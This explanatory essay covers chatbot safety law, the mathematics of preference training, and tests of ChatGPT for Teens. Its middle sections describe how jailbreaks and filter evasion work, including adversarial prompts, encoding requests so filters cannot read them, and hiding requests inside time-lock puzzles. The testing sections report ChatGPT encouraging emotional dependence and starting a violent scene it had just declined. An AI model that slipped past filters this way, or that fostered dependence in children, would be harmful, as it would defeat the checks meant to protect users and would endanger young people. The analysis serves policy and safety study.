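England's standards show the most obvious difficulty with legal duties. The 2025 version expects products to prevent harmful content "effectively and reliably". If that means every time, no general-purpose chatbot can comply, and a school could comply only by not using one. Strict penalties for every failure would also push developers to make chatbots refuse too much, because regulators rarely hear from pupils whose harmless questions went unanswered.

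A law can require reasonable precautions without demanding perfection. California requires a published procedure and reasonable measures, and Ofcom is examining how X assessed risks, handled complaints and decided what to remove. A company can do these things even though its model will sometimes fail. Negligence law is similar. Under the Hand formula, a court weighs the burden of a precaution against the harm it would be expected to prevent. A company whose strong filters missed an unusual attack would have a good defence, unlike one that had never turned its filters on.

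Under strict product liability, even careful developers may have to pay damages. Supporters can reply that a company is better able than a bereaved family to insure against the loss. But large enough damages might lead small developers to leave the market or drop useful features, so this argument depends on courts setting a sensible standard for what counts as a defect.

### Age checks and children's privacy

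A company can give children stronger protection only if it can tell which users are children. The Oregon complaint alleges that until August 2026 children could open ChatGPT accounts without any check of their age or parental permission. Yet in the same week as the eight state suits, a mother and her two children brought a proposed class action over OpenAI's acquisition of children's data. A company that verified everyone's age by collecting identity documents or pictures of faces would hold more sensitive information about both children and adults.

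Lawmakers can reduce the loss of privacy from age checks. They could have an independent service check a user's age, send the chatbot's operator only a yes or no, and then delete the document. They could also require checks only for riskier features, such as sexual content, and not for ordinary homework questions. Some privacy would still be lost because users have to trust the checking service, and some people have no suitable document. Users could also avoid one country's checks by making their connection appear to come from another.

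Alerts in schools also reduce pupils' privacy. A pupil may avoid asking about her sexuality or a problem at home if she knows the product records her questions. England's expectations require clear privacy notices and an assessment of the risks to personal data, but these can't make the conversation private. The alerts would also be less useful if there were too many. Suppose pupils send 10,000 prompts a day and the system wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of them (again, invented numbers). Staff would receive 50 false alarms a day and could easily overlook a pupil who needed help.

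### When compliance becomes paperwork

A company can satisfy a rule on paper without making its users much safer. X, for example, promised Ofcom that it would review reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85 per cent of them within 48 hours. X met both targets in its first quarterly report, but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively it was taking illegal content down, because a moderator can review a post quickly and wrongly leave it up.

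One better measure would be the share of illegal posts that X removes. Ofcom also plans to check the company's figures against its own tests. The same approach would suit schools. An inspector could test a product with conversations like those pupils have, and check both its answers and whether a member of staff receives and responds to its alerts. Testing would cost more than collecting a supplier's assurances, and the inspector would have to repeat it whenever the developer changed the model.

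## Can harmful output be reduced to zero?

A law that requires a chatbot to prevent harmful content every time makes sense only if some chatbot could comply. Some people think each failure is a fault that developers can find and repair, so enough repairs should eliminate failures. Others think failures follow from how the systems work, so repairs can only make them rarer. Several mathematical results are relevant to this dispute, starting with the formula behind preference training.

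### What preference training does to a rare answer

The training objective described earlier balances an answer's reward, r, against a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model, π₀. For a single prompt, the training looks for the probabilities π(y) that maximise the average of

r(y) − β × log[ π(y) / π₀(y) ]

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution, which takes only a few lines to derive. Since r(y) equals β × log e^(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into one:

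−β × log[ π(y) / (π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)) ]

The lower part of the fraction is the answer's original probability multiplied by an exponential of its reward. Over all possible answers, these products don't usually add up to 1, so they aren't yet probabilities. Dividing each by their total, Z, fixes that:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

With this definition, the average that training maximises equals β × log Z, which is constant, minus β times the average of log[π(y) / π*(y)]. That last average measures how far π is from π*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical, so the best possible model is π*. New training methods, such as *FestDPO* (2026), still start from this solution.

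Nobody can compute Z for a real chatbot, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But Z cancels when one answer is compared with another:

odds of harmful against safe = original odds × e^(−gap)

Here the gap is the safe answer's reward minus the harmful answer's reward, divided by β. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1 per cent of the time and the gap is 10 (both numbers are invented). The odds of a harmful answer start at 1 to 99, and training divides them by about 22,000, leaving a chance of about 1 in 2.2 million. A service that gives a billion answers a day would still produce about 460 harmful ones a day on average.

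| Gap | Chance of a harmful answer | Expected failures at a billion answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 | 10 million a day |
| 5 | 1 in 15,000 | 68,000 a day |
| 10 | 1 in 2.2 million | 460 a day |
| 20 | 1 in 48 billion | One every 48 days |
| 30 | 1 in a million billion | One every 2,900 years |

Both sides can find support in the table. No finite gap reduces the chance to zero, but a gap of 30 makes it effectively zero. The fact that the formula never reaches zero is therefore a weak argument, and the formula's assumptions matter more.

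The formula assumes that the original model gives every answer a probability above zero, which *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) states explicitly. This is normally true of the network itself, but the software that picks the tokens may discard the least likely ones, which makes some answers impossible. The formula also assumes that every reward is finite and that training finds the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

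The example also assumes, much less realistically, that the gap is the same for every prompt. Suppose instead that the gap is 30 except on one prompt in a million, where the reward model wrongly scores a harmful answer as good and the gap is zero. Of a billion answers a day, 1,000 would respond to such prompts, and 1 per cent of those, or 10 a day, would be harmful. Widening the gap on the other prompts would not prevent any of these harmful answers. Nearly all the remaining failures in this example come from mistakes in the reward, and a developer who found them could correct them.

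### When an attacker chooses the prompt

An attacker looks for the prompts on which the model does worst, so a low average rate offers limited protection. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this into a theorem. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = α × P(bad) + (1 − α) × P(good)

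Training makes α, the weight of the bad part, very small. But a model continues whatever text it receives, and each sentence that the bad part would be more likely to write raises the odds that the model continues in the same vein. If each such sentence multiplies the odds by e^d on average, the two parts are about equally likely after

n ≈ log(1/α) / d

sentences. With α at 1 in 2.2 million and d at 5, that is about three sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds fewer than one and a half. Wolf and colleagues conclude that alignment which reduces a behaviour without removing it isn't safe against hostile prompts.

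Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on a chat version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion weights. The theory predicted that a prompt of about three sentences would make the model misbehave, and it did so at about that length. However, nobody can extract the "bad part" of a real model, so they used a copy that they had trained to behave badly. They tested for disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which are very different from help with weapons. The theorem also assumes that the bad part stays bad whatever the prompt, but some newer training teaches models to recover after a bad start. It doesn't cover filters either, or limits on prompt length, which Wolf and colleagues mention as a possible defence.

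In the same year, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) made a similar case about filters in *LLM Censorship*. They began with Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will behave acceptably. A filter that had to recognise every malicious program would face this problem. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because computers have limited memory and chatbots' answers have limited length.

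Their second argument does allow for those limits. Suppose a model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user chooses, and the filter doesn't have the code. Any harmless-looking text could then be a harmful one in disguise, so a filter that must never let a disguised text through has to block everything. The conclusion follows from these assumptions, but they are demanding. The model has to apply the code accurately, and the code has to stay hidden from the filter, although a filter that reads the whole conversation may detect the user's request for it.

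Glukhov and colleagues also point out that a user can combine several harmless answers into something harmful. Even judging each answer correctly on its own wouldn't prevent this. They recommend the usual methods of computer security, such as monitoring users and controlling access.

### Hiding a request from a weaker filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) contains the best-known result on filters. It uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool, to prove that a filter much weaker than the model it protects can receive harmful prompts that it cannot distinguish from harmless ones.

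A time-lock puzzle is quick to set but takes a known, large amount of work to solve, however many computers the solver uses at once. In one version, the solver repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Starting with 2 and dividing by 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9 and so on. To reach the hundredth result, the solver has to take the steps in order, because each one uses the previous result. The person who set the puzzle has a shortcut from number theory because she knows that 77 is 7 × 11. The hundredth result is the remainder of 2 raised to the power 2¹⁰⁰, and she can replace that exponent with 16, its remainder after division by 6 × 10. Four squarings then give her the answer, 9. With numbers this small, a solver would soon notice that the results repeat. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody knows a practical way to recover them from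 their product.

Ball and colleagues use such a puzzle to hide a harmful request. A hypothetical attacker encrypts the request with the puzzle's solution, which produces a string that looks random. The attacker then runs a program that writes ordinary prompts, using the string in place of the program's random choices, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. The model, which Ball and colleagues design for the purpose, recovers the string from the prompt, takes the time to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot solve the puzzle in time, so it can block the disguised prompts only by blocking innocent ones at nearly the same rate.

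The theorem has several conditions:

- **The puzzle is hard.** Nobody has proved that repeated squaring has no general shortcut, though decades of experience suggest that it has none. Such confidence has been wrong before. Quanta Magazine, in an article on the foundations of cryptography, recalls that Lewis Carroll called one cipher "unbreakable" in 1868, five years after a German officer had broken it.
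- **The filter is far weaker than the model.** In the formal version, the filter's running time must grow more slowly than a certain root of the model's. A filter that always used a tenth of the model's computing would fall outside the theorem.
- **The filter can't see inside the model.** It may test the model with prompts during its own training, but it can't read the model's weights or its internal activity.
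- **Innocent prompts are varied.** If users could send only a few different prompts, the attacker would have nowhere to hide the string.

The proof takes any model and constructs an altered version with this weakness. It doesn't show that the original model has the weakness, or that ChatGPT or any other existing product would decode such a prompt. It also doesn't estimate how often a real filter fails.

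Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters. It applies even to filters with more computing power than the model, but it relies on an unusual definition of harm. An imaginary judge, which neither the model nor the filter can consult, decides whether an answer is harmful. The judge represents what happens in the world after someone acts on the answer. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain customers. They accept that if harm were easy to recognise, an output filter would be easy to build.

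In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) found that this proof constructs the judge along with the model. The model hides a message in an innocent-looking answer, and the judge calls the answer harmful because it finds the message. The filter can't read the message, so it can't tell this answer from a safe one. Villa and colleagues note that a judge whose verdicts a computer could work out would itself be a filter. The theorem therefore seems relevant to plans whose harm nobody can foresee, but much less so to a poison recipe or a cruel message, which a competent reader can recognise as harmful.

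Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents the research as showing that systems like ChatGPT can never be completely safe. Its headline claims more than the theorems prove. They show that no weak external filter can guarantee safety for every possible model, so a developer might still protect one particular model very well.

### Failure rates that fall and then flatten

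Theorems don't show whether real failure rates stop falling, so measurements would be valuable. A July 2026 preprint by Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, offers some. It considers training that keeps possible every answer the original model could give, as the formula for preference training does, combined with filters that may query the model only a limited number of times per prompt.

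Dutt and colleagues' simplest filter samples several answers from the model and returns the one that looks least risky according to a list of keywords. A second filter also takes into account the answer's length and signs of confidence, and a third uses some of its queries to set a risk threshold. They gave each filter a budget of 1, 4, 16 or 64 queries. Their prompts came from a set of cybersecurity scenarios and a public collection of unsafe requests. The table gives their results for the simplest filter, which did best at the largest budget.

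| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | 42% harmful | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues describe this as a plateau above zero. That is a fair description of the smallest model's results, but the largest model's figures hardly show a plateau. Between 1 query and 16, each quadrupling of the query budget cut the largest model's harmful rate by about 29 per cent on average. The next quadrupling, to 64, cut it by 25 per cent. If the rate kept falling like this, it would approach zero, but slowly, and each further cut of about a quarter would take four times as many queries.

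The choice of filter probably explains much of the remaining harmful output. Suppose each answer from the largest model had an independent 24 per cent chance of being harmful, and the filter could recognise every harmful one. All 16 answers would be harmful about once in 8 billion prompts, so the filter would almost always have a safe answer to return. But the measured rate after filtering was 12 per cent. Either the model gave harmful answers to some prompts nearly every time, or the filter often picked a harmful answer when a safe one was available. In the second case, a better filter would lower the rate.

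The preprint has other weaknesses. Dutt and colleagues used keywords rather than human readers to decide which answers were harmful, so a safe explanation of an attack might count as a failure. They report confidence intervals but not the number of prompts, which makes the precision hard to check. They call the second filter "white-box-inspired", but it doesn't read the model's internal activity. They also tested five better-known models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on a small set of prompts. They report some harmful answers from each but give no rates, and the models' developers have since released stronger ones.

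The preprint's theory is also incomplete. Dutt and colleagues only sketch their proofs. Their main proposition is that every filter with a limited number of queries leaves some minimum rate of harm, yet a filter that ignored the model and always refused would leave none. The proposition must therefore exclude such filters, though Dutt and colleagues don't say so. One of the supporting theorems gives a minimum that shrinks in proportion to the number of queries, so it sets a limit for any fixed number of queries but not one that holds for every number.

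The preprint is reasonable evidence that asking a model for more answers and choosing among them with a crude filter won't eliminate harm, but poor evidence about the trained filters described earlier, which read whole conversations or the model's activations.

### From a theorem to a working product

Most of the models in these proofs are contrived. Nobody would deliberately release a chatbot that unlocks hidden requests, and Ball and colleagues agree that their model's behaviour is artificial. But they argue that security researchers have often dismissed a theoretical weakness until somebody exploited it. In 2016 an attacker stole more than $60 million from contracts on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, by using a flaw that had seemed far-fetched. This is a good reason to treat the theorem as a serious warning. However, the Ethereum flaw already existed in working software, and nobody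 has yet found a commercial chatbot that behaves as Ball and colleagues describe.

A worst case may also be extremely rare in ordinary use. If one prompt in a billion billion defeated a filter, the weakness would hardly matter if users typed prompts at random, but it would matter a great deal if an attacker could find that prompt in an afternoon and share it. The effort needed to find a weakness is therefore more informative than its existence, and the theorems don't estimate that effort for a real product. Outside testers have measured it at anywhere from minutes to many hours of expert work, depending on the product and the subject.

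Filters that read a model's internal activity avoid one of the main conditions of Ball and colleagues' first theorem. In their construction, the model does the slow work of unlocking the request, so the request must appear somewhere in its computation. A probe on the activations could in principle detect it there without repeating that work. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals, which supports this kind of filter. They don't prove that such a filter would work, and a model might represent the request in a form that the probe has not learned to recognise.

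A program that refuses every request, or chooses only among approved replies, can still avoid all harmful output, but it loses most of its usefulness. The impossibility arguments apply to systems that must answer an open-ended range of requests, because those systems can't refuse everything they don't recognise.

Both sides of the dispute are therefore partly right. Developers can usually fix a particular jailbreak, and the large gains in the newest models' resistance show that such fixes add up. These gains don't show that developers will eventually eliminate every jailbreak. Nobody has proved that this is impossible for a given chatbot, but no developer of a general-purpose chatbot has a method that guarantees it.

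### What other engineers promise

Cryptographers, who proved the most striking of these theorems, don't demand zero risk from their own systems. Villa and colleagues explain that cryptographers call a system secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage. The chance of guessing a 128-bit key at the first attempt is about 1 in 340 billion billion billion billion, and people rely on such keys for their banking. Virus scanners are much less reliable. Glukhov and colleagues note that scanners face the same theoretical barrier as filters, since no program can recognise every malicious program, but companies install them anyway and add other defences.

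Engineers of dangerous machinery also work to a stated failure rate. The target mentioned earlier, one unsafe failure in a million hours, allows for some failures. It isn't comparable to a chatbot's rate of one failure in 2.2 million answers, because a machine's failure rate usually describes wear and chance under known conditions, while people can deliberately make a chatbot fail more often. The severity of failures also varies far more for a chatbot. If the 460 daily failures were rude jokes, few people would object to the product, but 460 detailed answers about suicide methods would be intolerable.

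A developer would therefore have to state, for each kind of harm, at least the failure rate in ordinary use and the effort a determined attacker needs to get harmful output. Manufacturers rate some safes in a similar way, by how many minutes they withstand an expert with specified tools.

Even the first figure, a failure rate of 1 in 2.2 million, is hard to establish. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below p, a tester needs about 3/p independent trials without a single failure, which here means about 6.5 million answers. The prompts must resemble real use, and a grader that makes almost no mistakes must check every answer. The developer would have to repeat the test after every significant change to the model. For the last row of the earlier table, one failure in a million billion answers, the same test would take a service with a billion answers a day more than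 8,000 years.

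## Do safeguards for children work in practice?

Some safeguards for children fail so often that a dozen test accounts are enough to raise serious doubts, whereas distinguishing a very rare failure from none can take millions of test answers. These safeguards also depend on much more than the model. A parental alert helps only if the company knows that the user is a child, her parent has linked an account, a detector flags the danger, the message arrives in time and the parent responds well. If each of the five steps succeeded nine times in ten (an invented figure), the alert would help in only 59 per cent of cases.

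### What ChatGPT for Teens does

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 for ages 13 to 17. It is the ordinary chatbot with extra instructions, filters and settings, not a separate app or model. Under the rules announced in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), ChatGPT should not use romantic language with these users, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A default setting reduces graphic content, sexual and violent role-play, viral challenges and extreme beauty ideals, and teenagers can't turn it off themselves. Study mode gives hints instead of answers, and reminders encourage breaks.

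All of this applies without a parent's involvement. A parent who wants more control has to link her ChatGPT account to the teenager's. Either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that the parent can then switch off features such as voice and image generation, and can set two schedules that are off by default. The teenager can't use ChatGPT during quiet hours, while new chats merely start in Study mode during study hours.

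OpenAI alerts a linked parent in a few serious situations, but the parent can't read the teenager's conversations or watch what the teenager is doing. When OpenAI's systems flag a conversation about self-harm or disordered eating, a trained reviewer examines it and decides whether to notify the parent. The company aims to do this within an hour of the prompt, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The alert briefly describes the type of concern but includes no transcript. OpenAI also notifies the parent if it deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence.

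The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI tells the parent, but the parent loses both the settings and the alerts. This seems like a serious gap, but a teenager who couldn't unlink the accounts might open a second one as an adult, and her parent would get no notice of it.

*Understanding Parents' Desires in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* (Driscoll, Vucharatavintara and colleagues, 2026) describes most existing controls as coarse, because they determine whether a child can use AI but not what happens in a conversation. Google's Family Link, for example, lets a parent turn the Gemini chatbot on or off, with a minimum age of 13. Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, announced in late 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. An outsider can check such a ban more easily than a rule about friendly language, but it also removes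 any benefit of the conversations, and it works only if the company can tell who is under 18.

### Guessing who is a child

A teenager who gives her real age goes straight into ChatGPT for Teens. If she claims to be 19, her protection depends on age prediction. A model estimates whether she is under 18 from the age she stated, the subjects she discusses, the times of day she is active and how long her account has existed. An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a separate company. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes these within seven days and never passes them to OpenAI.

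As with a filter, setting age prediction to miss fewer teenagers means wrongly restricting more adults, and OpenAI has had trouble with both errors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing a Wall Street Journal report from early 2026, says the system at times misclassified roughly 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so the error could have affected up to 12 million. The real number was probably lower, because teenagers who give their true age don't depend on the prediction.

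Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that advises families on technology, tested the system through its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute. For *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then behaved like young adolescents. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, school lockers and middle-school homework. No account moved to the teenage version, even when a tester said she was 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

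OpenAI responded that it deliberately requires several signals and can take up to two weeks to decide (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). The test ended about halfway through that period, so it shows that a 13-year-old can spend at least a week on an adult account, but not that the accounts would never have been moved. OpenAI says users get some added protection while it decides, though less than in ChatGPT for Teens.

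An adult may type "I'm 13" as a joke or in a story, which is a decent reason not to rely on one statement, but it seems a weaker reason to delay the full protections. An adult mistakenly placed in the teenage version for two weeks is only annoyed and can correct the error with a selfie, while a child in a crisis may come to harm before two weeks are up.

### What held up in testing

The institute ran more than 4,000 prompts on accounts registered to teenagers, about half before the launch and half afterwards, using the same prompts in both periods to see what had changed. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play both times, and it generally gave no instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. It handled less explicit requests less reliably. It sometimes answered as a tester's jealous partner, and in one case it declined to act out a violent scene and then began the scene in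 the next sentence.

Support for teenagers in a crisis was less reliable. Three psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource. The institute counted what each reply offered.

| Content of the reply | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| Refers the user to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
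| Offers a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encourages telling a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The institute's main criticism, that ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the referrals it should have made, comes from the third row. A reply that only told a girl to wake her mother would count as a miss, which seems a little harsh. The fall from 77 to 74 per cent amounts to about six prompts and may be chance. Hotline referrals fell further, by about 20 prompts, but the change varied widely by topic. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent for depression and from 88 to 77 for suicide and self-harm, while for drug use it rose from 4 to 58. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two periods, so the new teenage settings may not be the cause.

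OpenAI told Fried that its larger dataset shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s over the period. This is compatible with the institute's finding, because the increase could come from more conversations about distress or from showing hotlines to people who don't need them. The institute found that ChatGPT offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, none of which called for one. To answer the criticism, OpenAI would have to publish the share of serious conversations in which ChatGPT offered no help.

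The institute's clinicians often approved of the advice itself. In one conversation, ChatGPT correctly recognised signs of physical danger from an eating disorder and repeatedly told the 13-year-old to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. But on matched prompts, the replies had risen from about an eighth-grade to a tenth-grade reading level. Before the launch, almost every reply to a crisis prompt included a question, often to check whether the user was in immediate danger, but afterwards only 13 per cent did. An hour into one conversation about disordered eating, the app asked the user to rate it in the App Store.

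OpenAI gave ChatGPT a clear rule against friend-like talk, but the model didn't reliably follow it. The institute sent 168 prompts about feelings and relationships from a 13-year-old's account and a 17-year-old's, and most answers were much the same as before the rule. When a tester wrote that her friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it told her, "You don't have to stop talking to me."

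The limits on homework and time were weaker still. With Study mode off, a reminder about it appeared in 91 per cent of homework trials, but ChatGPT still completed all 80 assignments, whereas it had completed about 80 per cent before the launch. Testers could leave study hours set by a parent in seconds. OpenAI confirmed to Fried that it had intentionally designed study hours as a flexible default, not a lock. Testers also found a way around quiet hours, which OpenAI does present as a block.

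In nearly 2,000 prompts, the testers saw two reminders to take a break, both in single conversations of more than 150 messages. None appeared in three-hour sessions spread over several chats. Few teenagers use ChatGPT for that long. Income Magazine's *OpenAI restricţionează informaţiile despre arme oferite adolescenţilor prin ChatGPT*, relaying Reuters, gives OpenAI's average for teenagers as under 15 minutes a day, and Engadget reports that fewer than 2 per cent spent more than three hours in a row. But break reminders are meant for these heavy users, and if there are still about 100 million underage users, well over a million could be in this group.

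### The alerts that never arrived

The most worrying result is that, in tests of parental alerts, no parent's account received one, within the hour or later. The institute created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and had testers play four teenagers: one suicidal, one harming herself and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and in all of them the tester stated the problem explicitly.

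Two older accounts in the wider tests, both registered to 13-year-olds, did produce alerts. Before the launch, one account received 541 prompts that the psychiatrists thought called for a crisis resource. Its linked parent got two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. After the launch, the second account received 251 such prompts, and its linked parent also got two alerts, both within the hour. Neither later alert gave the time of the conversation, and no more followed, although the testers kept raising the same subjects.

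The institute concludes that alerts seem to depend on weeks of accumulated history and not on how serious a message is. If so, a girl who has used ChatGPT only for homework could disclose suicidal thoughts for the first time without ChatGPT alerting her parents.

OpenAI's simpler explanation is that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It told the institute this when it reviewed a draft of the assessment, and later updated a help page to mention the delay. The company argues in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". It also told Engadget that a technical issue may have delayed messages. The accounts that did produce alerts had been in use for weeks, so the linking delay fits those results as well as the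 institute's theory does.

The institute checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. It stands by its interpretation. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* reports that the institute had confirmed with OpenAI before testing that the teenage features were fully launched. That is a weak reply, because a feature can be fully launched and still not be active on a newly linked account.

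The longer-linked accounts are the better evidence, but their value depends on how many there were. Suppose, for illustration, that there were six. If alerts caught 90 per cent of such conversations, the chance of missing all six would be 0.1⁶, or one in a million. If alerts caught only 40 per cent, the chance would still be only about 5 per cent. With two accounts, the result could easily be bad luck. Repeating the test on accounts linked for several days, some with a history of distress and some without, would settle most of the argument. Neither side seems to have published such a test, and in early November OpenAI was still making the same objection.

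OpenAI's explanation is also not entirely reassuring, because a parent who links the accounts on the evening they become worried gets no alerts for the first few hours. When the institute tested the product, parents had little way of knowing this.

ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies, including some whose services it evaluates, and the OpenAI Foundation pays for part of the institute's work. Such funding would normally raise a suspicion of leniency, but the institute gave ChatGPT its worst rating, "unacceptable risk", for everyone under 18. Common Sense Media also campaigns on children's use of technology, which gives it a reason to publicise failures, so the published counts are more useful than the rating.

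### What an alert can tell a parent

Even an alert system that worked very well would often be wrong, because few teenagers are in a crisis at any one time. Suppose 0.5 per cent of them are, and that alerts catch 90 per cent of these teenagers but also go out for 1 per cent of the others (all invented numbers). The chance that an alert is right is

P(crisis | alert) = (0.005 × 0.9) / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.01) ≈ 0.31

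Among 100,000 teenagers, 500 are in a crisis, and the parents of 450 of them receive an alert. The parents of 995 teenagers who are not in a crisis also receive one, so about 31 per cent of the alerts are correct.

After an alert, the chance of a crisis is therefore almost 1 in 3, up from 1 in 200, which is ample reason for a parent to ask her daughter right away how she is. As with a teenager who withdraws from her friends, asking is better than confiscating her phone, because the girl may only have been researching an essay or worrying about a friend.

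OpenAI's reviewers can reduce false alarms by approving only the clearest cases, but they will then miss more teenagers in crisis. The table shows what might happen if stricter review caught 60 per cent of crises and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of the other teenagers. It also shows the original system with only one teenager in five linked to a parent.

| For every 100,000 teenagers | Crises caught | Crises missed | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
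|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system, all linked | 450 | 50 | 995 | 31% |
| Stricter review, all linked | 300 | 200 | about 100 | 75% |
| Original system, one in five linked | 90 | 410 | 199 | 31% |

Low uptake is the main reason teenagers are missed in this example. The detector in the last row is as good as the one in the first, but 400 of the 410 missed teenagers have no linked parent to alert. Those teenagers have to rely on ChatGPT's replies, which is why it matters so much when ChatGPT leaves out a hotline or doesn't ask a question it should.

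A linked parent can also be the wrong person to tell. One of the institute's fictional teenagers lived with an abusive father, and an alert to him might have put her in danger. OpenAI's reviewers may be able to recognise the danger if she mentions the abuse, but a crisis service or a teacher could be a safer contact.

### What parents want and what they use

Driscoll and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 parents of children aged 6 to 18. They had a language model write short exchanges between a child and a chatbot, asked four parents to judge how realistic these were, and chose 12 for the interviews. Most of the 12 looked harmless. In one, a child asks whether she can climb on the roof to see the stars better.

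The parents worried about things that an ordinary filter would miss. Many objected when the chatbot failed to find out what the child meant or why she was asking. They wanted it to explain its refusals, correct misunderstandings, use language suited to the child's age and refer some matters to a person. Most also wanted an immediate alert when a child raised a sensitive subject. They disagreed about how much they should see, and wanted settings they could adapt to their own child.

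ChatGPT for Teens offers much less than this. A parent can switch off image generation but can't ask ChatGPT to handle religion or dieting as the family would. The institute also detected no difference between answers to 13-year-olds and answers to 17-year-olds. Some of the gap is deliberate, since more alerts and access to transcripts would take away much of a teenager's privacy. The study also didn't test whether giving parents what they wanted would keep children safe. It recorded what 24 parents said they wanted after reading single exchanges. Driscoll and colleagues cite earlier research in which heavy reliance on restrictions left children worse at regulating themselves.

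Parents who want controls do not necessarily use them, either. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published on the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky argue from experience with social media that parental controls fail to help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. They asked OpenAI how many parents and teenagers had linked their accounts. The company's launch announcement gives no figure, although OpenAI could easily count them. Many parents may not know that their teenager has an account to link. In a survey cited by Driscoll and colleagues, 64 per cent of parents whose teenagers had used generative AI did not know that they had done so.

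### A tool for pupils and a tool for teachers

In schools, a teacher can sometimes mediate a child's use of a model, depending on the product. The Californian news organisation CalMatters reported that Adobe Express for Education, a design tool for schools, produced sexualised images during a primary-school task. A single report can't show how often this happens, but it suggests that a product sold for classrooms can fail during ordinary work, when no pupil is trying to defeat its safeguards.

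A teacher who tries out the task beforehand gets less protection than she might expect, because the software generates a new picture each time. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is unsuitable (again, an invented number). If she tests the task with five pictures, she has a 0.5 per cent chance of seeing the problem. If 30 pupils then make five pictures each, the chance that at least one of them sees an unsuitable picture is 1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰, or about 14 per cent, and she will probably learn of it from a pupil.

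Oak National Academy, a public body that provides free lesson materials in England, built its AI lesson assistant for teachers rather than pupils. The assistant drafts a lesson, filters check it for harmful content, and the teacher reviews the result before any pupil sees it. The teacher can catch problems the filters miss because she knows, for example, which pupil has just lost a parent and might find a particular story upsetting.

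A teacher checking the material would notice a sexualised picture at a glance, but she could miss a wrong date in a subject she doesn't normally teach, especially late on a Sunday. Her review also works only for material prepared in advance. A pupil who wants feedback on a paragraph, or help with algebra at nine in the evening, can't wait for a teacher to approve each reply. For a class of nine-year-olds, though, a school could get much of the benefit by having the teacher generate the pictures and letting the pupils choose among them.

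### Whether controls create false confidence

The institute warns that ChatGPT for Teens could give parents false confidence in protections that often don't work. It tested a chatbot, not families, so the claim about false confidence is a prediction. Some parents may relax once they have linked the accounts, while others may start a conversation they would not otherwise have had because they are setting up the controls.

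The danger depends on what parents conclude when they get no alert. With the invented numbers above, if a system catches 90 per cent of crises, the chance that a teenager without an alert is in a crisis falls from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 2,000, which is quite reassuring. If it catches only 10 per cent, the chance falls only to 1 in 220, which is hardly reassuring, and parents can't tell at home which of these systems they have.

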